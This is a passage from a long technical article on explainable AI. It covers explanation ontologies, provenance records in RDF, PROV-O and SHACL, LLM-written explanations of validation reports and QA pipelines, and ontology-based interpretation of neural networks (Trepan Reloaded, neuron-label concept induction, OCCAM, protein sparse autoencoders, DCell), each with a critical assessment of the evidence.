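The explanation of Drug B almost meets this definition. It is based on a recommendation that used scientific knowledge, but the record doesn't connect the guideline to a study. If we add that a study called trial9 generated the guideline, the reasoner will classify explanation1 as scientific as well as contrastive. This happens even if trial9 found that Drug B was useless, because the definition requires only that a study exists and that the right relations connect the explanation to it.

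The looser conditions create the same problem more often. A record with a dataset and a statement of consequences seems to qualify as a fairness explanation even if the statement has nothing to do with bias. In one of the five demonstrations in the 2024 paper, a program looked for the health questionnaire with the most representative patients. The reasoner labelled the explanation contextual because patients take part in questionnaires, which made the questionnaire part of their environment. The paper acknowledges that this is "less obvious". The label is logically correct but seems unlikely to match what a user means by context.

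Everyday explanations are the hardest type to express in logic, since no reasoner can determine whether an account will appeal to a particular reader, but they were among the types clinicians needed most. In the diabetes study, everyday and contextual explanations together made up more than half of those required, and the everyday ones were often "clinical pearls", or lessons from a doctor's own experience.

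Still, the types are useful for planning, because a designer who starts from the table is less likely to give every user the same explanation. In a demonstration with credit applications, a data scientist received the rules for approval, a loan officer received examples of typical approved customers, and an applicant received the factors that had helped and those that would have changed the result.

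### What the competency questions test

Ontology builders often test their work with competency questions, questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. The 2020 paper has five. One asks which AI models can generate trace-based explanations, and the answer is knowledge-based systems and decision trees. Another asks what to do for a user who wants numerical evidence about patients on a drug. The answer is to choose a statistical explanation and run an inductive task with a clustering method.

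The 2024 paper has six questions about the ontology and seven about its demonstrations. The query for "Why should I eat spiced cauliflower soup?" returns the fact that cauliflower is in season.

These tests show that the ontology has a place for each answer and that a query can retrieve it. A design without a slot for past cases would fail on a question about them. But the same team wrote the ontology, the data, the questions and the queries, so success was likely. The tests also don't show that the stored answers are good. A query for example counterfactual questions returns "What other factors about the patient does the system know of?", which is not a counterfactual question.

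Chari and colleagues also showed the evaluation to two system designers from their own laboratory, who suggested clearer wording for some questions. Nobody measured whether designers build better systems with the ontology, or whether doctors and patients understand the resulting explanations. The study with clinicians can't test the ontology because it came earlier and shaped the ontology's design.

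The work involved is moderate compared with encoding a biology textbook. The second version of the ontology has 1,707 classes including its imports, and 135 of them are its own. But a designer currently has to fill the slots by hand in an editor such as Protégé, and reasoning is somewhat slow. A hospital with thousands of recommendations a day would need a program to write the records, and somebody would have to check that program.

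### Making a stored explanation inspectable

Storing an explanation in RDF, rather than as a paragraph of text in a log file, lets other people's programs trace it back to its sources and check whether parts are missing.

The short names in the example stand for IRIs, which are globally unique names that look like web addresses. If two hospitals use the same IRI for a guideline, a program can combine their records without guessing whether they mean the same document. But W3C leaves open what most IRIs refer to, so the hospitals still have to agree on that. An RDF graph is also a snapshot with no built-in notion of time. If the guideline changes next year, the old explanation will be misleading unless the guideline's IRI identifies the edition that the system used.

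Provenance comes next. PROV-O, W3C's ontology for provenance, divides the world into entities (such as a document or a recommendation), activities (such as one run of a program) and agents (such as a person or a piece of software). This is a PROV-O record for Drug B:

```
:run42  a  prov:Activity ;
    prov:used               :finding , :guideline ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith  :adviserVersion3 ;
    prov:endedAtTime        "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .

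:recB  prov:wasGeneratedBy  :run42 .
```

Anyone who doubts the recommendation can find out which version of the software produced it, when, and from what inputs. (The clinical example attaches "used" to the recommendations, but in PROV-O only activities can have that relation, so here it is attached to the run.) If the guideline turns out to contain a mistake, the hospital can also use SPARQL to list every recommendation from a run that used it.

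The third requirement is a check for gaps. OWL is poorly suited to this because of the open-world assumption: even if an axiom states that some activity generated every recommendation, a reasoner finds nothing wrong with a record that names none. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, works on what the data actually contain. Its conditions are called shapes, and this one requires at least one generating activity for each recommendation:

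```
:RecommendationShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  eo:SystemRecommendation ;
    sh:property  [ sh:path      prov:wasGeneratedBy ;
                   sh:minCount  1 ] .
```

The record above links recB to run42, but there is no such triple for recA. A SHACL validator therefore reports a violation:

```
[] a sh:ValidationResult ;
    sh:focusNode                  :recA ;
    sh:resultPath                 prov:wasGeneratedBy ;
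    sh:sourceConstraintComponent  sh:MinCountConstraintComponent ;
    sh:resultSeverity             sh:Violation .
```

The violation is that recA has too few values for "was generated by". The clinical record lists recA as an output of task1, but in a different vocabulary, which this shape does not check. So a violation may mean that information is missing or only that it is expressed in another way.

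### Where the standards stand in late 2026

W3C is revising all three standards, and the most relevant change for explanations is in RDF 1.2. It lets one triple appear inside another, so a system can record a claim without asserting it:

```
:claim1  rdf:reifies  <<( :drugB  :suitableFor  :patient7 )>> ;
    prov:wasGeneratedBy  :run42 .
```

This records that run42 produced the claim that Drug B suits patient 7. It doesn't add the claim itself to the graph, so a reasoner draws no conclusions from the claim, and the graph can also record a second claim that contradicts it. An archive of AI outputs needs something like this because some outputs will be false. RDF 1.1 allows the same thing with an older, wordier method.

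W3C calls a finished standard a Recommendation. None of the new versions had reached that stage by early September 2026:

| Standard | Latest Recommendation | Status of version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RDF | 1.1, from 2014 | Candidate Recommendation, 7 April 2026 |
| SPARQL | 1.1, from March 2013 | Working Draft, 25 June 2026 |
| SHACL | From July 2017 | Working Draft, 28 August 2026 |

W3C publishes a Candidate Recommendation after wide review, to gather experience from people who write software for it. According to W3C, the part that defines RDF's meaning can advance only when at least two independent programs pass each test. Lassila (2026) told the working group in April that its first two documents had taken more than three years to reach this stage. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) and *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) are still Working Drafts, an earlier stage. The SHACL group had hoped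 to move on in January 2026, Car wrote to reviewers, so its schedule has slipped by at least seven months. Its draft includes ways to check claims like claim1. The older Recommendations are the safer choice for now for an archive that has to last.

### xpSHACL: putting violations into words

The violation for recA is precise, but few doctors could read it. Publio and Labra Gayo (2025), in *xpSHACL*, describe a program that has a language model translate such reports into ordinary language and suggest repairs. It works like this:

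1. A standard validator finds a violation, and the program extracts the node, the relation and the constraint involved.
2. The program builds a small tree of reasons. For a class without a label, the tree contains the requirement (at least one label), the observation (zero labels) and the inference (zero is less than one).
3. It computes a signature from the kind of constraint, the relation and the general type of violation. If its store already has an explanation for that signature, it reuses the text.
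4. Otherwise it collects related material, such as comments on the shape and other nodes with the same fault, and gives everything to a language model.
5. It stores the new text for next time.

Publio and Labra Gayo call the tree a justification tree, but it is a trace of the check rather than a minimal set of axioms. The trace is faithful because a SHACL check of this kind consists of counting.

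xpSHACL was tested on public vocabularies. Of the 868 vocabularies in the attempted download, 431 could be processed, and 416 of those broke at least one rule of good design. The 145,910 violations had only 12 different signatures, so the language model had to write 12 explanations. The store supplied the text in 2,289 of 2,301 lookups, or 99.5%. In a separate test on one small dataset, the plain validator took about 4 seconds, while xpSHACL took about 65 seconds on its first run and about 20 on later ones.

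This is good evidence that reuse saves time and money. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because it comes only from the authors' inspection of a sample of explanations, with a user study left for later. The printed example also has problems. It correctly reports that the class ObservableProperty lacks a label, but one of its four suggestions is to make sure that the rule requiring labels exists, and there could be no violation without that rule.

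Reuse can also make a true explanation false. The signature doesn't record which class is at fault, yet the text mentions ObservableProperty. If the program reused that text for a violation in another class, the user would read about the wrong class. The model is instructed to describe the type of violation and not the particular data, but this example suggests that it doesn't always do so. The signature, as described, also omits the number in the constraint, so a rule requiring two labels could receive an explanation written for a rule requiring one. Since only 12 texts cover so many violations, someone could check them all by hand in an hour, and it would be well worth doing.

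### Putting a system's data flows into words

A SHACL check takes one simple step, whereas a question-answering system may take many, some of them inside neural networks. *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2025) uses Qanary, a framework that divides question answering among separate components. For example, one component may find the names in a question, another may link each name to an entry in a knowledge graph, and a third may write the final query. Each component fetches its input from a shared store with a SPARQL query and writes its output back as triples.

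These triples are better evidence than a record written afterwards, because the later components work from them. If one component links "Berlin" to the town in New Hampshire, the next component receives that link. A user who gets a wrong answer can go through the steps and find the one that introduced the mistake.

Schiese and colleagues turned the queries and triples into English in two ways. One used fixed templates with gaps, such as a sentence stating how many results a component had added. The other gave the same data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, usually with one or two sample explanations. Three experts in question answering rated the texts from 1 to 5:

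| What the experts rated | Templates | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input queries: correctness | 3.67 | 4.50 | 4.50 to 4.72 |
| Input queries: usefulness | 3.67 | 3.83 to 4.06 | 3.78 to 4.11 |
| Output triples: overall quality | 3.70 | 3.59 | 3.71 |

The ranges cover prompts with different numbers of samples. The language models were clearly better than the templates at describing queries correctly and slightly better on usefulness. They had no real advantage for the output triples, where a difference of 0.01 means little with only three raters. Part of the difference on queries may be due to the templates, which were fixed texts with no blanks to fill in.

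The output explanations were also checked for factual errors and scored out of 6. With one sample in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged between 5.6 and 6.0, depending on the type of sample. One generated text with a score of 4 included a resource that did not exist in the data and left out the position of the name in the question. A template can't invent a resource, since it only copies values into gaps. Both models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but a reader still can't spot an invented resource without checking the triples. It would therefore make sense to show the triples next to the text, or to have a program check that every resource in the text occurs in them.

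Even a perfect text would describe only a component's input and output. Schiese and colleagues chose this limit because the internal workings of many AI components can't be explained properly. The user learns that the component selected the Berlin in New Hampshire, perhaps with a confidence of 0.8, but not why it was selected.

### When a record is in order but wrong

The same gap affects the record for Drug B. Suppose that adviserVersion3 is a language model, and that the hospital's software records everything it puts into the prompt. The triple "run42, used, guideline" then shows only that the model received the guideline, not that the guideline made any difference, since the model may have relied on its parametric knowledge instead.

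Nothing described so far would reveal this. Every IRI leads to a real document, the SHACL validator reports no violation once recA has its missing triple, and the query returns the guideline as the reason. If a study is attached, the reasoner also classifies the explanation as scientific. A language model could then turn the record into a clear paragraph that matches it, and the explanation would be well formed, traceable and plausible but still not faithful.

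Finding out takes the same kind of experiment as for the hospital's neural network, and the record helps because it identifies the exact inputs and software version. An auditor can swap in a guideline that prefers Drug A and rerun the adviser several times, since a language model's output can vary between runs. The auditor can also store these runs in PROV-O, linked to the original explanation, so that the next person to query it will find any evidence against it.

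## Naming what a trained neural network has learned with ontology concepts

An auditor who reruns a recorded case with a different guideline can learn whether the guideline mattered, but not what else the model picked up in training. To find that out, researchers have to study the trained network itself. Some use ontology concepts to name what they find, either in a simpler model that imitates the network or in the network's internal parts. The network computes every answer without the ontology, so each name is a hypothesis about the network that needs its own test.

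### A decision tree that imitates the network

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, such as whether a loan applicant is married, and a reader can follow the path from the first question to the outcome. Trepan, a program from the 1990s, builds a decision tree that approximates a neural network. It has the network classify many examples, some of them artificial, and looks for questions that separate the cases the network accepts from those it rejects. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) describe Trepan Reloaded, a version they modified to give priority to questions about general concepts, on the hypothesis that people understand these more easily.

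The original program picks the question with the highest information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the network's decision:

```
H(S)     = − Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)             over the network's possible decisions c
IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|Sj| / |S|) · H(Sj)    over the possible values j of feature X
```

S is the set of examples that reach this point in the tree, H(S) is the uncertainty about them, and Sj is the subset of S with value j. If the network approves 50 of 100 loans, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A question that splits the applicants into one group with 45 approvals out of 50 and another with 5 out of 50 reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so its gain is 0.53 bits.

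Trepan Reloaded multiplies this gain by a weight taken from the ontology:

```
IC(X)  = 1 − log(n) / log(N)
IG′(X) = (1 − IC(X)) · IG(X)
```

Here N is the number of concepts in the ontology and n is the number that are at least as specific as X. The information content, IC, is therefore high for specific concepts and low for general ones. The paper's sample ontology has 13 concepts. Gender has an n of 4 (Gender, Male, Female and the empty class, which is a subclass of every class), so it keeps 54% of its gain. LoanApplicant has an n of 2 (itself and the empty class), so it keeps 27%. A question about LoanApplicant would have to separate the network's decisions twice as well as one about Gender to have the same chance of selection.

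This weight depends only on the contents of the ontology. Adding subclasses to Gender would make the program more likely to split on gender, even if the network stayed the same. Features that are missing from the ontology score zero and can't appear in the tree. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so Confalonieri and colleagues' example tree, which splits on gender first, includes neither.

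A bank's customer would probably read that tree as evidence of sex discrimination. The network might discriminate, but the program favours gender for reasons unrelated to the network, and you can't tell from the tree alone which explanation is right. Someone could find out by changing the gender on some applications and running the network again.

Fidelity, in this literature, is the share of test cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on heart-disease records, and extracted small, medium and large trees from each:

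| | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: agreement with the network | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Heart disease: agreement with the network | 89.2% | 88.2% |
| Loans: correct answers | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Heart disease: correct answers | 86.0% | 82.8% |

Using the ontology lowered the trees' fidelity by at most about one point and their accuracy by somewhat more. But a tree with high fidelity doesn't necessarily use the same features as the network. The loan trees built with and without the ontology agreed with the network almost equally often, even though only those built without it could use credit history.

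### What the user study measured

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees on 63 students, friends and acquaintances, 28 of whom had a doctorate. In four tasks, participants used a tree to classify a case, judged statements such as "your level of education can affect the decision outcome", rated which tree in a pair was easier to understand, and said what a rejected applicant, for example, could do to change the outcome. They did not know which trees came from the ontology version.

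| Task | Correct: Trepan | Correct: Trepan Reloaded | Seconds: Trepan | Seconds: Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Find a way to change the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

People also felt more confident with the ontology trees and rated them easier to understand. These results are better than those of any proof format in the Dresden studies. The ontologies were also small, with fewer than 30 classes and about 65 axioms each.

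It is less certain that general concepts caused the improvement. The study had only six pairs of trees, three for each network, and its statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not between individual trees. The ontology trees were also slightly simpler, although their advantage remained after the analysis controlled for this. The ontologies may also have happened to favour familiar features. Testing new trees from other datasets would be a better check than adding participants.

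The more serious problem is that participants' answers were marked against the tree, not the network. Education can't appear in a loan tree built with the ontology, so the correct answer to the statement about education has to be "false", even if the network relies heavily on education. A participant could answer every question correctly and come away with a wrong belief about the network. The study is good evidence that people could read these trees, but whether they understood the network better depends on how faithful the trees were, which nobody tested beyond the agreement rates.

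### Labelling a hidden neuron

An ontology can also supply names for parts inside the network. A hidden neuron, one between the input and the output, combines numbers from earlier neurons into one number, its activation. If its activation is high for pictures of beds and for little else, "bed" seems a reasonable label. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) find such labels by concept induction, which searches an ontology for a class expression that fits a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones.

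Their network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, bedrooms, streets and skyscrapers. It was right on 86% of the validation images. They examined the 64 neurons of its dense layer, a layer near the output, one at a time:

1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and noted the neuron's highest activation.
2. Photographs that produced at least 80% of that peak became positive examples, and those that produced at most 20% became negative ones. They left out everything in between.
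3. People had already listed the objects in each photograph for ADE20K, a public image collection. A program matched these object names to identically spelled classes in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.
4. A program called ECII searched for the class, or combination of classes, that best separated the two sets. The older and more thorough DL-Learner could not cope with a hierarchy of this size.
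5. They searched Google Images for the label and tested whether the new pictures activated the neuron.

ECII ranked its candidates by coverage, the share of examples that a label sorts correctly:

```
coverage(E) = (positives that E fits + negatives that E does not fit) / all examples
```

For neuron 1, the best candidate was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Dalal and colleagues collected 233 new pictures of crosswalks and used 186 of them for a first check. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the pictures collected for other labels. They used the remaining 47 for a statistical test. The neuron's median activation was 4.13 for these pictures and 0 for the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

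Neuron 1 clearly responds more to pictures of crosswalks than to most other pictures, but "cross_walk" may be too narrow a label. Dalal and colleagues noticed that some of the other pictures that activated it showed roads or bushes, and "bushes, bush" had nearly the same coverage as "cross_walk", at 0.993. They also asked GPT-4 for a label, and its suggestion, "Street Scene", did about equally well, with 92.1% of its own pictures activating the neuron and 29.9% of the rest. Since "street" is one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognize, a neuron close to the output might well respond to streets in general. Testing the neuron on a photograph of a street without a crosswalk would help show whether it does.

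### Comparing three sources of labels

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other labeling methods. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text together, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words, and needs no object lists. For the second method, they gave GPT-4 the object lists for the positive examples and for a small selection of the negative ones, and asked it to name what distinguished the positives.

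A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the neuron, and as validated if those pictures also produced significantly higher activations than the rest.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons with a validated label | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct validated labels, as reported | 19 | 5 | 12 |
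| Distinct validated labels in the paper's result tables | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Concept classifiers: mean accuracy, linear | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Concept classifiers: mean accuracy, non-linear | 91.5% | 92.6% | 88.9% |

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated and so could not be labelled. Concept induction found confirmed labels for 20 of the other 50. The reported total of 19 distinct validated labels is one too high. "Skyscraper" was the label of two neurons, and "building", the label of neuron 0, failed the statistical test.

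The paper concludes that concept induction did best, but this depends on counting distinct labels. GPT-4 found validated labels for more neurons, so it did better if the aim is to explain as many neurons as possible. It often repeated labels, giving "Street Scene" to four neurons, for example, but that isn't a fault if all four respond to streets. Distinct labels are useful if the aim is to list everything a layer can detect.

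The last two rows of the table show a different test, of whether a concept can be read from the whole layer. For each concept, Dalal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the 64 activations whether a picture showed it. CLIP-Dissect's concepts scored level with those from concept induction on one version and about one point higher on the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Dalal and colleagues point out that concept induction supplied 69 concepts and CLIP-Dissect only 22, and that concept induction's best 22 average 96%. But this compares the best third of concept induction's list with all of CLIP-Dissect's. The fair conclusion is that the two methods tied, with GPT-4 somewhat behind.

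Another advantage of concept induction is that, in principle, anyone can check how it arrived at a label. GPT-4 and CLIP can't be inspected this way, and Dalal and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another. But the evidence for a label comes from the new pictures, so if they support "Street Scene", it makes little difference that an opaque model suggested it.

### How much a neuron's label establishes

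The rule for confirming a label ignores how the neuron responds to other pictures. Neuron 43 got the label "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, because 95.5% of pictures of central reservations activated it, but 85.0% of the other pictures did too. The statistical test does compare the two groups, and neuron 43 passes it because its activations are typically more than twice as high for pictures of central reservations. But this kind of test can only establish that a neuron responds more strongly to central reservations than to other things, not that it detects them.

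The paper also almost certainly uses "activates" more loosely than its tables state. They define it as reaching at least 80% of the neuron's peak, but the results for neuron 3, labelled "night_table", don't fit that definition. A typical picture of a night table produced an activation of 2.50. The other pictures had a median activation of only 0.35, yet 55.7% of them counted as activating the neuron, so the threshold can't have been above 0.35. Probably any response above zero counted, which makes the 80% target much easier to reach.

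Coverage is a poor predictor of which labels will hold for new pictures. Most pictures barely activate a given neuron, so there are many more negative examples than positive ones. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a label that fitted no picture would have a coverage of 0.99. Every label in the results had a coverage of at least 0.961, including those that failed on new pictures. "Paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the new pictures of paper towels and jars activated its neuron. A measure that gave the positive and negative sets equal weight would probably have ruled out some of the failed labels before the new pictures were downloaded.

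The Wikipedia hierarchy contributes less to the labels than its size suggests. It contains only subclass links and none of the relations that SNOMED CT uses to define a disease, and the resulting labels are single classes or pairs. Many of them, such as "utensils_canister" and "left_arm", look like the annotators' object names rather than more general classes that the hierarchy could have added. Neuron 36 was labelled "tap, crapper", for which GPT-4 found the better word "Bathroom". A reasoner could have inferred that a room with a shower and a toilet is a bathroom, but only from an axiom that this hierarchy lacks.

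The labels also depend on what the annotators noticed. If nobody listed a crosswalk in a photograph, the search treats the photograph as having none, which is a closed-world assumption. Features that annotators never list can't become labels. For the classifier that recognized horses by a watermark, concept induction would probably have returned "horse" or "grass" for the neuron that detected the watermark, because object lists don't normally mention watermarks. The new pictures might have exposed the mistake if they came from sources without the watermark.

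Even a perfect label would describe only what makes a neuron respond, not whether the response affects the network's answer. Later parts of the network may give that neuron little weight. One could test this by setting neuron 1's output to zero and checking whether the network still recognized streets. Dalal and colleagues did not do this, so their labels can't yet explain why a particular photograph was classified as a street.

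### Textures in agricultural networks

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) have since applied the method to networks with a known fault. Earlier work had found that some networks trained on plant photographs could classify tiny patches from the corners and centre of a picture, most of which showed little or nothing of the plant. On a collection of crops and weeds, the networks were right 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had evidently learned something about the background. The researchers tried to find out what the hidden neurons responded to in these patches.

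Object names would be useless for a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, so each patch was described by measurements of its edges, textures and shapes. The range of each measurement was divided into intervals, and each interval became a class in an OWL ontology. DL-Learner then searched for the classes that distinguished a neuron's positive patches from the others. The search used closed-world reasoning, which is harmless here because every patch has a value for every measurement.

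Their check was stricter than the one in the 2024 study. They held out 30% of the patches, split these by whether they fitted the label, and required activations to be significantly higher for the patches that did, with at least a medium-sized difference. They started with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found a candidate label for 77,027 of them, of which 48,013 were suitable for testing and 13,164 passed (27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of the original combinations). If no association had been real, only about 2,400 would have reached statistical significance, so many of the labels must reflect something in the networks.

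The pass rate fell from 40% in the middle layers to 12% in the deepest ones. This is plausible, because early layers of image networks tend to respond to simple patterns and later ones to objects. Edges and one kind of texture had the highest pass rates, both above 60%, but these families were tested only in the middle layers, where pass rates were higher overall. A language model had selected which measurements to test in which layers. One family of shape measurements produced no usable labels, because all 7,759 searches that returned a result returned "Thing", the OWL class that contains everything.

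If the labels captured the networks' dependence on background, one might expect more of them to pass where the dependence was stronger. They did not:

| Collection | Accuracy on patches, above guessing | Labels that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and weeds | 41.1 points | 29.0% |
| Images for weed spraying | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
| Cassava leaves | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane leaves | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
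| Flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% |

The five collections show no sign of a strong connection, but they are too few to rule out a weak one. The two columns measure different things. A label passes when the vocabulary describes a neuron well, whether or not the network relies on that neuron for a shortcut. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi caution that the associations don't establish which features influence a decision, and suggest altering the features in the images next.

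These labels are also hard to read. A typical class in the ontology contains all patches with a certain texture measurement between 0.105 and 0.150. This definition is precise and formal, but a farmer would learn nothing from it until someone connected these intervals to words such as "wet soil" or "tyre tracks".

### Removing a concept from the picture

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, do alter the images, though they test a whole classifier instead of single neurons. Their method needs no access to the network's interior:

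1. A language model that can process images lists concepts it finds in a picture, such as "beak" and "feathers".
2. A second model marks the area that each concept occupies.
3. A third model erases that area and fills it in to match the surroundings.
4. The classifier rates the edited picture, and the drop in its confidence becomes the concept's score.

The score is f(x) − f(x′), where x is the original picture, x′ is the edited one and f is the classifier's confidence in its original answer. This is the same kind of experiment as deleting warfarin from Ana's record. The method could also detect the watermark if the language model listed it, because the concepts don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

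Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that uses a network's internal activations to locate concepts. They tested both on 15,380 pictures and three classifiers. Erasing one of OCCAM's concepts lowered the classifier's confidence by 47% to 52% on average, compared with 44% to 49% for CE-FAM. Erasing the most important concept in each picture lowered it by 94% to 96% for OCCAM and 84% to 88% for CE-FAM.

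Unlike the neuron labels above, these drops are causal evidence, but they are easy to overinterpret. In the paper's example, the classifier appears to depend much more on "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" than on "beak" or "eye". Erasing the parrot removes the whole bird, including its beak, so a large drop is unsurprising. For this comparison, Russo and colleagues excluded only areas that covered at least 99% of the picture. In a separate experiment, they corrected the scores for size, and these corrected scores are a better basis for claims about what matters to a classifier. Comparing each concept with a random area of the same size would be better still.

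The filled-in area may itself disrupt the classifier. Russo and colleagues counter that the edited pictures, as a collection, are statistically very similar to the originals. That makes gross damage unlikely, but an odd patch in a particular picture could still affect the classifier.

OCCAM uses an ontology at the end of its analysis, when it stores every picture, concept, edit and score as triples. A language model then queries this graph to write a report on how the classifier recognizes a class such as macaws. Four language models and 30 people rated such reports for five classes on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports based on the graph averaged 4.78, compared with 4.31 when the model writing them received the same results as plain text and 4.23 when it received them in a simple structured file. Among the human raters, the gap between graph and text was only 0.15 points. The raters judged whether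 a report fitted a set of pictures, so the scores measure plausibility. The graph's advantage may also come from being able to query the results, which any database would allow. Russo and colleagues use a reasoner only to check that the graph is consistent.

Nobody has to write this ontology by hand, which removes most of the work that AURA and SNOMED CT required. But its only knowledge of birds is what the language model proposed. Its triples record experiments on a classifier. Like the provenance records for Drug B, they are useful because a sceptical reader can check the evidence, which here is the edited picture behind each number.

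A full test of the label for neuron 1 would combine the two approaches. Researchers would first erase the crosswalk from photographs of streets and check whether the neuron's activation fell, which tests the link from the concept to the neuron. They would then restore the crosswalk, silence the neuron and check whether the network's confidence in the answer "street" fell, which tests the link from the neuron to the answer.

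### Labels for features of protein models

Single neurons may be poor units to label, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead. These small networks learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. In the model examined in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), for example, 2,560 numbers for each building block of a protein become 16,384 features, with exactly 64 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing.

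Proteins are a promising place to try ontology labels because biologists have already done the annotation. The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it, and curated databases attach its terms to known proteins. A researcher can look for features that are active on proteins with a given annotation. Like earlier work, *ProtSAE* (2025) interprets features using a dataset that links proteins to biological concepts.

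With thousands of features and many concepts, some features will match a concept by accident. Running the same comparison on features from an untrained network would show roughly how many. Features without a match may stand for properties that the annotations don't cover, mixtures of several properties, or nothing a biologist would recognize.

The enzyme study instead used GPT-5 to describe all 16,384 features. This complete coverage doesn't show that the descriptions are correct, because a language model can describe almost anything, whereas a comparison with an ontology can find no matching term. An ontology term also has a definition and a list of proteins annotated with it, so another laboratory can repeat the comparison. A free description needs a test on new proteins before it deserves the same confidence. Dalal and colleagues did a similar test when they tried GPT-4's labels on new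 pictures.

*ProtSAE* also uses the annotations while the features are still being learned, to push certain features to be active for certain concepts. This should produce more features with clear names, but it makes a match between a feature and a concept weaker evidence about the original model, because the training encouraged it. The method is a step towards networks built to follow an ontology from the start, such as DCell.

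Labelling a feature also does not show that the model uses it. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) tested a related question on a general-purpose chat model. They trained it to predict how proteins fold and then to name the Gene Ontology terms that apply to a protein. The model scored 0.683 out of 1, against 0.638 for a matched model without the folding training. The researchers then intervened on the representation that the model builds while folding a protein, and found that its predictions about function depended on that representation. This supports a causal role for the representation as a whole. Showing that a feature labelled with a particular Gene Ontology term does what its name suggests would require changing that feature alone and checking whether the model became more or less likely to predict that function.

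## DCell: a neural network shaped by the Gene Ontology

Researchers can give each biological process a place in a neural network before training, instead of searching for it in the trained network. Ma, Yu and colleagues did this with the Gene Ontology in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (2018). Their network, DCell, predicts how fast yeast will grow with some of its genes deleted. It has a small group of neurons for each of 2,526 terms in the ontology, and the connections between the groups follow the connections between the terms. They call this a visible neural network because every group has a name.

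The ontology helps shape how DCell computes its answers, but it contributes much less than it does in SNOMED CT. There, a reasoner classifies a disease as appendicitis by applying a definition of appendicitis. DCell has no definition of DNA repair, only a list of the genes involved and a position in the hierarchy. Training determines what the neurons at that position compute.

### How the ontology becomes a network

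DCell's input is one number per gene, 1 if the gene is deleted and 0 if it is intact. The group for a term receives signals only from the groups for its child terms and from the genes that biologists have assigned directly to the term. It combines them as follows:

```
O(t) = BatchNorm( tanh( W(t) · I(t) + b(t) ) )
```

I(t) is the list of signals that reach term t, and O(t) is the resulting state of the term's group of neurons, with one number for each. Training sets the weights W(t) and offsets b(t). Tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1, and BatchNorm rescales it so its values stay comparable across training examples.

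Each group has 20 neurons or 0.3 times the number of genes under its term, whichever is larger, so a term with 200 genes gets 60. The network has more than 50,000 neurons in total. Ma and colleagues trained it on several million genotypes. The Ideker Lab at the University of California San Diego, which built DCell, puts the data at about 12 million measurements.

In a network this deep, the lower groups might learn little of use if training checked only the final answer. DCell therefore has a separate readout for every group, and training penalises the errors of all of them:

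```
Loss = average over genotypes of
         (growth predicted from the root − measured growth)²
       + 0.3 · Σ (growth predicted from term t − measured growth)²    over all other terms t
       + a penalty for large weights
```

The auxiliary losses in the second line push each group towards a state that is informative about growth. Because the training data contain no measurements of DNA repair, these losses do not push the DNA repair group to represent that process.

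### From two deleted genes to slow growth

Suppose that researchers delete the yeast genes RAD57 and REV7. RAD57 helps the cell mend broken DNA by using an intact copy as a template, and REV7 helps it copy its DNA past a damaged spot. In simplified form, this part of the network looks like this:

```
RAD57  →  recombinational repair  ┐
                                  ├→  DNA repair  →  ...  →  whole cell  →  growth
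REV7   →  translesion synthesis   ┘
```

1. The inputs for RAD57 and REV7 change from 0 to 1.
2. This changes the states of the groups for recombinational repair and translesion synthesis.
3. Both groups send their states to DNA repair, the first group here that can respond to the combination.
4. The change travels up to the root, and a final step turns the root's state into a growth rate.

A single neuron can detect when both lower processes have failed. Let a and b be 1 if the respective process has failed and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes tanh(4a + 4b − 6) gives −1.00 if both processes work, −0.96 if one has failed and 0.96 if both have. It behaves like a logical "and", which fits a cell that can survive on either process alone. Ma and colleagues found that some relationships DCell had learned followed Boolean logic of this kind.

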